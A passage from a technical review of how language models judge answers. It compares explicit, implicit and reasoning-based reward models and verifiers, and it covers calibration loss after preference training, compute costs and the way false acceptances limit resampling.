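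Rewarding correct answers can damage calibration even if the model forgets nothing. Suppose a model correctly estimates that one answer is 70% likely to be right and another 30%. If it samples them in those proportions, it is right 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. If it always gives the first, it is right 70% of the time and earns more reward, but it now assigns that answer a probability of 100%. Common benchmarks also encourage guessing because, as *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes, they score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

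Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base and SFT versions were fairly well calibrated, but the DPO version was not. They expected this because SFT still uses the log loss of pretraining, while DPO doesn't. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that every later stage of OLMo-2's training, including SFT, made calibration worse. Nakkiran and colleagues measured confidence by adding up answers with the same meaning, while Tan and colleagues averaged token probabilities, which also rise when a model settles on fewer wordings. This difference could explain why the two papers disagree about SFT, since that is the stage at which the stories of OLMo-2 and Zephyr became more predictable.

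Tan and colleagues then tried to recover the lost calibration. They had the base model compute probabilities for the trained model's answers. They also fitted a linear map from the trained model's internal vectors to the base model's, without correctness labels. The table gives the calibration error on TriviaQA (lower is better).

| Trained model | Its own probabilities | P(True) verdict | Base model's probabilities | Linear map | One rescaling number, fitted with labels |
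|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.173 | 0.248 | 0.031 | 0.039 | 0.023 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.341 | 0.211 | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.090 |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.212 | 0.206 | 0.027 | 0.031 | 0.029 |

The linear map did almost as well as the base model, so most of the information behind the base model's confidence was still in the trained network. Rescaling with a single number worked about equally well, which suggests that much of the damage was general overconfidence. Asking the models to state their confidence in words gave errors of 0.177 to 0.289, little better than their own probabilities. The base models weren't always reliable either, with errors of 0.23 to 0.32 on Natural Questions.

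Calibration also differs from the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. A model that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence has no calibration error, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. The loss of calibration is therefore weak evidence that preference training harms judgment. It does make probabilities a less suitable measure of judgment, as do other problems found in tuned models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, a bias that matters for self-grading. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to paraphrased questions than its base version.

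### Judging ability that is already there

The models that Kadavath and colleagues tested gave useful verdicts after pretraining alone, so later training doesn't create the ability to judge from nothing. Changing only how a model gives its verdicts can also improve judgment considerably. In *V1* (2026), models chose among 16 of their own solutions, either by scoring each one separately or by comparing them in pairs. GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on programming contest problems rose from 66.1% with separate scores to 73.3% with comparisons. The separate scores often failed to distinguish the solutions. For one problem, Qwen3-4B gave 12 of 16 programs the top score, although only 4 were right.

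Models also fail to use what they know about a problem. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that Qwen2.5-7B chose the wrong one of two responses on 37% of the questions it had solved itself, where guessing would fail on 50%. This overstates the problem somewhat, because a model can solve a multiple-choice question by luck. But when the prompt included the correct answer, the judges in the study were right about 95% of the time. Rewarding the model both for solving the question first and for giving the right verdict reduced the failure rate by 16.2% in relative terms, compared with 6.9% for rewarding only the verdict.

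Wang and colleagues' results with a visual judge give a rough idea of how much judge training helps. They sampled 128 answers to each question and compared several ways of choosing one. Averaged over five benchmarks, a single answer was right 54.9% of the time and a majority vote 58.3%. When the model chose the answer, it was right 59.4% of the time before judge training, only 1.1 points better than the vote, and 64.0% after training, a further gain of 4.6 points.

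But this doesn't show whether training added new ability or made existing ability easier to use. Comparing solutions in pairs gained 4 to 10 points in the reported examples, which overlaps with the 5 to 17 points gained by training the maths models to verify. The base model therefore seems to have a substantial part of the ability, but these studies don't show exactly how much. The training studies also started from instruction-tuned models, so they can't show how much of the ability earlier training stages had already brought out.

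Training on very little material could help show whether training after pretraining adds new ability or draws on ability the model already had. *Unleashing the Reasoning Potential of Pre-trained LLMs by Critique Fine-Tuning* (2025) trains on critiques of different solutions to a single problem. One problem can't teach much mathematics, so a broad improvement would have to come mostly from existing ability.

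A cleaner experiment would use invented facts, as *The Future of Facts* does, but include them in pretraining. Researchers would then train copies of the base model to judge some of the facts, using from a few dozen to many thousands of labelled verdicts, and test each copy on the remaining facts. The verdict training would never mention those facts, so a correct verdict would have to draw on what the model had stored in pretraining. If a few dozen labels produced most of the improvement, the training would mainly have brought out existing ability. For maths, the researchers would leave whole topics out of the verdict training and also measure how well the model solves problems, since it may judge better only because it solves better.

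Running the same experiment on two networks pretrained with different losses would address the main question. If a little verdict training removed the difference between the networks, the loss would have affected only how easily a developer can get a judgment from them. If the difference remained after extensive verdict training, the loss would have affected what the networks learned.

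## Consequences for reward models and verifiers

Developers build most reward models and verifiers on next-token models whose pretraining they do not change. They still choose how to read a judgment from the network, which wrong answers to train it on and how to test it. The method of reading the judgment can by itself change accuracy by ten percentage points or more, so poor accuracy is weak evidence of poor pretraining.

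### Three readouts on one backbone

An explicit reward model is the added output layer described earlier, which scores the network's vector $h$ for a question $x$ and an answer $y$:

$$r_{\text{explicit}}(x,y)=u^{\top}h(x,y)$$

An implicit reward model needs no new layer. It compares the answer's probability under the trained model $\pi$ with its probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before this training:

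$$r_{\text{implicit}}(x,y)=\beta\ln\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\beta$ is a fixed positive number. DPO trains this reward, so any model trained with DPO is also a reward model. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises an answer's probability from one in a million to four in a million. The reward is then $0.1\ln 4\approx0.14$, but the model would still almost never write that answer.

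A generative verifier adds a question such as "Is the answer correct?" and uses the probability of "Yes". It can also write some reasoning $v$ first, and developers often average over $K$ samples of it:

$$r_{\text{generative}}(x,y)=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(\text{Yes}\mid x,y,v_k)$$

Explicit and implicit reward models usually train on pairs of a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$, with the same loss:

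$$\mathcal L=-\ln\sigma\big(r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)\big)$$

You can train a generative verifier with the ordinary next-token loss, using "Yes" as the target after right answers and "No" after wrong ones. Many recent verifiers are instead trained with reinforcement learning, with a reward for a correct verdict.

| Readout | Usual training | Work per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | Loss on pairs, or on right and wrong labels | One pass over the answer |
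| Implicit | The same loss on pairs | One pass with each of two models |
| Verdict in one token | Next-token loss on the verdict | One pass |
| Verdict after reasoning | Next-token loss on reasoning and verdict, or reinforcement learning | One pass over the answer, then one per token of reasoning, all $K$ times |

*Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) measured the time and computation needed to generate and verify answers to competition maths problems. Generating 32 answers to one problem took about 24 minutes on one processor. An explicit verifier with 1.5 billion parameters scored all 32 in 1.7 seconds and added 2% to the number of operations. A reasoning verifier with 32 billion parameters needed about 76 times as many operations as the explicit one to judge each answer once, and judging each answer twice took 57 minutes.

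The larger network accounts for a factor of about 21 in that comparison, so the reasoning itself multiplied the operations per verdict by only about four. Reasoning increases the waiting time much more, because the model generates its tokens one after another.

### Why implicit reward models generalise worse

Several groups had found that implicit reward models rank answers less accurately than explicit ones. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues looked for the cause. They trained both kinds from six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using the same data and loss. The table gives the percentage of answer pairs that each kind ranked correctly, averaged over the six models.

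| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (chat) | New responses of the same kind | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| UltraFeedback | The same responses, paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Maths and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH (maths) | New responses of the same kind | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Maths responses from another benchmark | 98.8 | 51.5 |
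| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

One proposed explanation is that an implicit reward model has a harder job. Raising an answer's reward also raises its probability, so the model seems to have to learn to produce right answers as well as recognise them. Razin and colleagues prove that it doesn't. To see why, multiply the probability of every right answer by $e^{\delta/\beta}$, leave the wrong answers alone, and rescale so that everything adds up to 1. Every right answer now has a reward exactly $\delta$ higher than every wrong one, which makes the model a perfect verifier. Yet the total probability of right answers has barely moved if it was tiny to begin with:

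$$\pi(\text{right}\mid x)\;\le\;e^{\delta/\beta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{right}\mid x)$$

With $\delta=1$ and $\beta=0.1$, the factor is about 22,000. If the right answers started with a total probability of $10^{-12}$, the model would still need tens of millions of attempts to produce one, even with the perfect verifier.

The theorem shows that such a model exists, but ordinary training might not find it. Razin and colleagues tested this with the route-ranking model mentioned earlier, an implicit reward model built on Pythia-1B. They trained it on pairs of routes through a network, where only one route in each pair was a Hamiltonian cycle, meaning that it visited each point once and returned to the start. On new networks, the implicit model ranked 99.3% of pairs correctly and the explicit version 98.0%. But the implicit model couldn't produce a correct cycle even for the networks in its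 training data.

Their own explanation is that implicit reward models depend too much on the particular tokens in an answer. Suppose the backbone stays fixed and only the output weights train. One step of training on a pair then changes the explicit reward of some other answer $\bar y$ to a question $\bar x$ in proportion to

$$h(\bar x,\bar y)^{\top}\big(h(x,y^+)-h(x,y^-)\big)$$

Training a reward model to prefer an answer also raises the scores of answers with similar vectors. Pretrained networks tend to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so training also raises the score of a paraphrase of the preferred answer.

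The implicit reward works differently. When the preferred answer is the single token "Yes" and the rejected answer is the single token "No", the difference in their log-probabilities equals the difference in their logits, because the softmax normaliser cancels. Training therefore changes only the output weights for "Yes" and "No". If "Sure" and "Nope" never appear in training, their rewards stay equal, and the model ranks them no better than chance. Razin and colleagues prove this for any one-token answers absent from the training data.

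With longer answers the effect can reverse. Words that could stand in the same place compete for probability, so making one preferred wording more likely can make another with the same meaning less likely. In one experiment, prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement, and training favoured four ways of agreeing over four ways of disagreeing. Explicit and implicit reward models both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still perfect, but the implicit ones had learned to prefer disagreement and were right only about 2% of the time.

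The researchers also tested two smaller differences between the readouts. An implicit reward uses the network's vectors at every token, not just the last, and it subtracts a reference probability. Neither difference explained the gap. But the token explanation doesn't account for every result in the table, since the implicit models trained on chat were ten points better on maths and code. The researchers leave the reasons to future work.

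This comparison bears on whether next-token pretraining harms judgment, because both sides have the same pretraining. Changing the readout lowered the score on ordinary chat responses by 10.6 points. Masked and next-token models in the matched Ettin pairs differed by only 2 to 4 points on deciding whether one sentence follows from another, though the tasks are too different for an exact comparison. Anyone who tested a next-token backbone only through its likelihood ratios could easily blame the pretraining for a weakness of the readout. The Hamiltonian experiment is also evidence against the idea that a network must judge badly if it has to judge through the same probabilities it uses to write.

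### Verdicts after reasoning

A generative verifier can use more computation on a difficult answer. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained Gemma models to write out their reasoning before answering "Yes" or "No". In one example, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for buying both, and the proposed solution takes 20% off $10 instead of $20. An explicit verifier scored this solution 0.999, while the reasoning verifier worked out the correct price and scored it 0.0015.

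The average advantage was much smaller than this example suggests. On college maths questions, the researchers drew 32 solutions per question and used a verifier to choose one. A single solution was right 47.6% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the explicit verifier's choice and 56.1% for the reasoning verifier's. However, the reasoning verifier's score for each solution was the average of 32 verdicts, which meant 1,024 verdicts per question. In abstract algebra, accuracy rose from 37.9% to 50.0% with the explicit verifier and to 53.5% with the reasoning verifier, so most of the gain there came from having a trained verifier at all.

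Without reasoning, the generative verifiers did about as well as explicit ones or slightly better. Razin and colleagues likewise found that one-token verdicts share the main strengths of explicit reward models. Writing a verdict therefore isn't much of an advantage in itself. Zhang and colleagues also found that training a verifier to write correct solutions improved its verdicts on every task, but too much of this training made them worse.

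The effect of reasoning is clearest when the same network judges both with and without it. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to name the better of two responses in its first token, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to reason first when the prompt asks it to. The table compares the model's two modes with other reward models built on Qwen3-8B. RM-Bench contains pairs of responses that differ subtly in content and may differ misleadingly in style, while JudgeBench tests objective judgment on hard tasks. All scores are percentages.

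| Reward model | Readout | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast-Slow, fast mode | One token | 87.5 | 80.3 | 65.1 |
| Fast-Slow, slow mode | After reasoning | 91.9 | 88.2 | 72.4 |
| BR-RM | After reasoning | 91.0 | 85.0 | – |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 | Explicit | 93.7 | 82.6 | 73.4 |

Reasoning added 4 to 8 points. When the model reasoned only after an uncertain quick verdict, it kept the same average accuracy and wrote 22.5% fewer tokens. But the explicit Skywork model led on two of the three benchmarks without reasoning. Its developers trained it on 20 million annotations, a thousand times as many examples as Wu and colleagues used. A large enough dataset can apparently make up for much of what reasoning adds.

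In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained several reward models from Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data, about 43,000 prompts with ranked responses. One of them, LatentRM, writes out its reasoning and then takes its score from an added layer rather than from a written number. Training rewards reasoning that makes the layer's ranking more accurate. The first results column gives the correlation between the model's ranking and the true one on data like the training data. The other columns give accuracy in per cent. PPE Correctness consists of hard questions, many of which need reasoning.

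| Readout | Similar data | RM-Bench | Hard part of RM-Bench | PPE Correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 0.718 | 75.7 | 61.6 | 65.8 |
| Written score, before training | 0.534 | 77.8 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| Written score, after training | 0.611 | 81.3 | 75.9 | 64.0 |
| LatentRM | 0.759 | 82.8 | 81.3 | 72.1 |

The explicit model fitted its training distribution better than the written scores did, but it did much worse where style was misleading. The paper describes it as generally weak on unfamiliar data, yet on PPE Correctness it still scored 1.8 points higher than the trained generative model, which training had made worse on that benchmark. The generative models also had an advantage in the comparison, because they read all the responses together while the explicit model scored each one separately.

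LatentRM's results suggest that a written score leaves out some of the information in the model's reasoning. LatentRM's added layer often ranked the responses correctly even when the written scores put the wrong response first. The results come from a single training run, so small differences may be noise.

The same paper then used each reward model to train a language model for 100 steps. Another model judged the responses, with a correction for length. The model trained with LatentRM's scores beat the untrained model 56.9% of the time and beat the model trained with the explicit reward model's scores 58.5% of the time. The explicit reward model may therefore have made the language model slightly worse, even though this reward model ranked familiar data fairly well.

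Other recent work also finds that the best readout depends on the task. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) tests judgments of long texts. Most of the top models on it are explicit classifiers, but most classifiers score only about 70% on the maths questions, and generative models do better on reasoning.

Reasoning doesn't guarantee a good score, either. *RightDiff* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B to list the differences between two responses, turn the important ones into criteria, apply each criterion and then give a verdict. The model scored 86.1% on RewardBench and 76.1% on RM-Bench. The table above includes stronger Qwen3-8B models, which the paper leaves out of its comparison when it describes its model as better than all open-source reward models.

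### Verifiers on the same budget

A developer who skips the reasoning can use the saved computation to generate more answers. Montgomery and colleagues compared the two approaches at equal total computation, using answers from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. The table shows how often each method of choosing among 32 answers was right. AIME is a mathematics competition, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions.

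| Way of choosing | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single answer | 67.0 | 51.9 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 63.5 |
| Highest explicit score | 79.1 | 60.8 | 63.9 |
| Vote weighted by explicit scores | 85.6 | 68.8 | 65.0 |

On its own, the explicit verifier did worse than a plain vote on both sets of AIME problems. With many answers to choose from, at least one wrong answer is likely to get a very high score. A weighted vote adds up the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer. If three solutions with the answer 12 score 0.4 each and one with the answer 15 scores 0.9, choosing the highest-scoring solution gives 15, but the weighted vote gives 12.

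On AIME 2025, explicit scores combined with voting beat the reasoning verifier by 6.1 points when the compute budget was enough to generate about eight answers, and by 2.5 points at twice that budget. The reasoning verifier, which also took votes into account, did better once the budget was enough for about 35 answers. By then, sampling more answers added little, and extra compute helped more when used to check them.

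This result is useful to someone with a fixed budget, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the readout, because the verifiers also differed in size. The explicit verifier had 1.5 billion parameters and the reasoning verifier had 32 billion. A reasoning verifier of intermediate size might overtake the explicit one sooner.

### False acceptances

A verifier's accuracy can be a poor guide to how far its accepted answers can be trusted. The share of accepted answers that are right is the first term in Song and colleagues' formula for the gap. The table gives this share for a generator that is right 30% of the time.

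| Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Balanced accuracy | Accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 85% | 66% |
| 99% | 20% | 89.5% | 68% |
| 90% | 5% | 92.5% | 89% |
| 50% | 5% | 72.5% | 81% |

Cutting false acceptances from 20% to 5% improves the result by 23 points, while accepting nearly all the right answers instead of 90% of them improves it by only two. The last verifier has a much lower balanced accuracy than the first because it rejects half of all right answers, but the answers it accepts are more likely to be right. It needs about 5.4 attempts per accepted answer, compared with 2.4 for the first.

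Sampling more answers can't fix false acceptances. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that if one picks at random among the accepted answers, the chance of ending up with a right one after $N$ attempts is

$$\frac{pa}{s}\big(1-(1-s)^N\big),\qquad s=pa+(1-p)b$$

Here $p$ is again the chance that an answer is right, and $a$ and $b$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that the verifier accepts. For the first verifier, the formula gives 27% after one attempt and 65.5% after ten, with an upper limit of 66%. On a harder question, where the generator is right 5% of the time, the limit is 19%.

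Hard negatives matter because false acceptances are unlikely to be spread evenly over wrong answers. Suppose four fifths of the wrong answers are obvious mistakes, which the verifier always rejects, and one fifth are plausible, which it always accepts. It then accepts 20% of wrong answers, as in the first row. More training on obvious mistakes can't improve it, but learning to reject three quarters of the plausible ones would reduce false acceptances to 5%, as in the third row. If the only wrong answers in a test were obvious mistakes, the verifier would have a balanced accuracy of 95% on that test, even though a third of the answers it accepts in use would be wrong.

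Real verifiers come fairly close to this pattern. On MATH-500, Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers fooled at least six out of eight language-model judges. Asking more judges, or the same one again, therefore tends to repeat the mistake and can even increase the share of wrong answers accepted. Suppose 30% of wrong answers each have a 60% chance of fooling any one judge, and the rest never do. One judge accepts 18% of wrong answers, but a majority of a very large panel accepts the full 30%, because most judges are wrong about each misleading answer. If the panel accepts no more right answers than a single judge does, its accepted answers are less reliable. Iyengar gives the exact condition for this and found that real judges met it on MATH-500 but not on GPQA.

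False acceptances limit weak generators the most. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) let models retry small programming problems until a program passed the original tests, then ran many further tests on it. Among the programs that passed the original tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often than those from stronger ones. Some of the weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

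Stroebl and colleagues also calculated how many retries are worthwhile if a wrong program does harm. The best number was often below ten, even if retries cost nothing. Problems that need many attempts tend to be hard, and a program that finally passes on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong.

### Choosing a backbone, negatives, readout and test

Very little evidence supports choosing a backbone by its pretraining objective. None of these studies pretrains two networks with different losses and then turns both into reward models in the same way. Masked encoders and diffusion models have made good verifiers, which shows that next-token pretraining isn't necessary, but not that it is worse. A practical drawback of masked encoders is that they can't readily write out their reasoning.

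The evidence for using a larger backbone is better, though the gains can be modest. Zhang and colleagues found that both explicit and generative verifiers improved with size. Doubling the Qwen3 backbone from 4 to 8 billion parameters raised the Fast-Slow model's average score in reasoning mode from 81.5% to 84.2%.

The arithmetic is a strong reason to include plausible errors among the negatives, and theory shows how hard it can be to learn to verify without examples of errors. Developers already select for difficulty in several ways. Montgomery and colleagues collected solutions from ten models and dropped every problem that all ten got right or all ten got wrong. Chen and colleagues had a partly trained model judge each pair eight times, then used the pairs it got right two to six times for reinforcement learning. This excludes pairs that are too easy and probably also some with a wrong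 label. Lee and colleagues discarded the 40% of examples that small networks could best predict from surface features of the text.

These are sensible precautions, but the papers' main results don't separate the effect of the selection from that of the rest of the training. Training on hard negatives is therefore better supported by argument than by direct measurement. POLAR collects answers from many models, which supplies varied negatives but doesn't ensure that they are wrong.

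The best-supported recommendation on readouts is to avoid likelihood ratios when the same answer can be worded in many ways. Theory and experiments on six models support this, although implicit models' better results on maths and code after chat training are a real exception. Reasoning before the verdict is also well supported for difficult or misleading comparisons, since several groups found gains with different backbones. For large numbers of easy comparisons, an explicit model is usually the better choice because it takes so little compute. On problems with a short final answer, it should be combined with voting. LatentRM, which combines reasoning with an added layer, looks promising, but the evidence comes from one run with a 4-billion-parameter model.

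The evidence is strongest that the choice of test set matters. Skywork's explicit model beats the Fast-Slow model's reasoning mode on RewardBench but loses to it on RM-Bench, so either benchmark alone would give a misleading ranking. A verifier needs testing on wrong answers from the generator it will judge, including plausible ones and reworded versions. Results for right and wrong answers should be reported separately. The correctness labels must also come from a better check than the verifier. Stroebl and colleagues could detect the faulty programs only because they had more thorough tests than the ones the programs had already passed.
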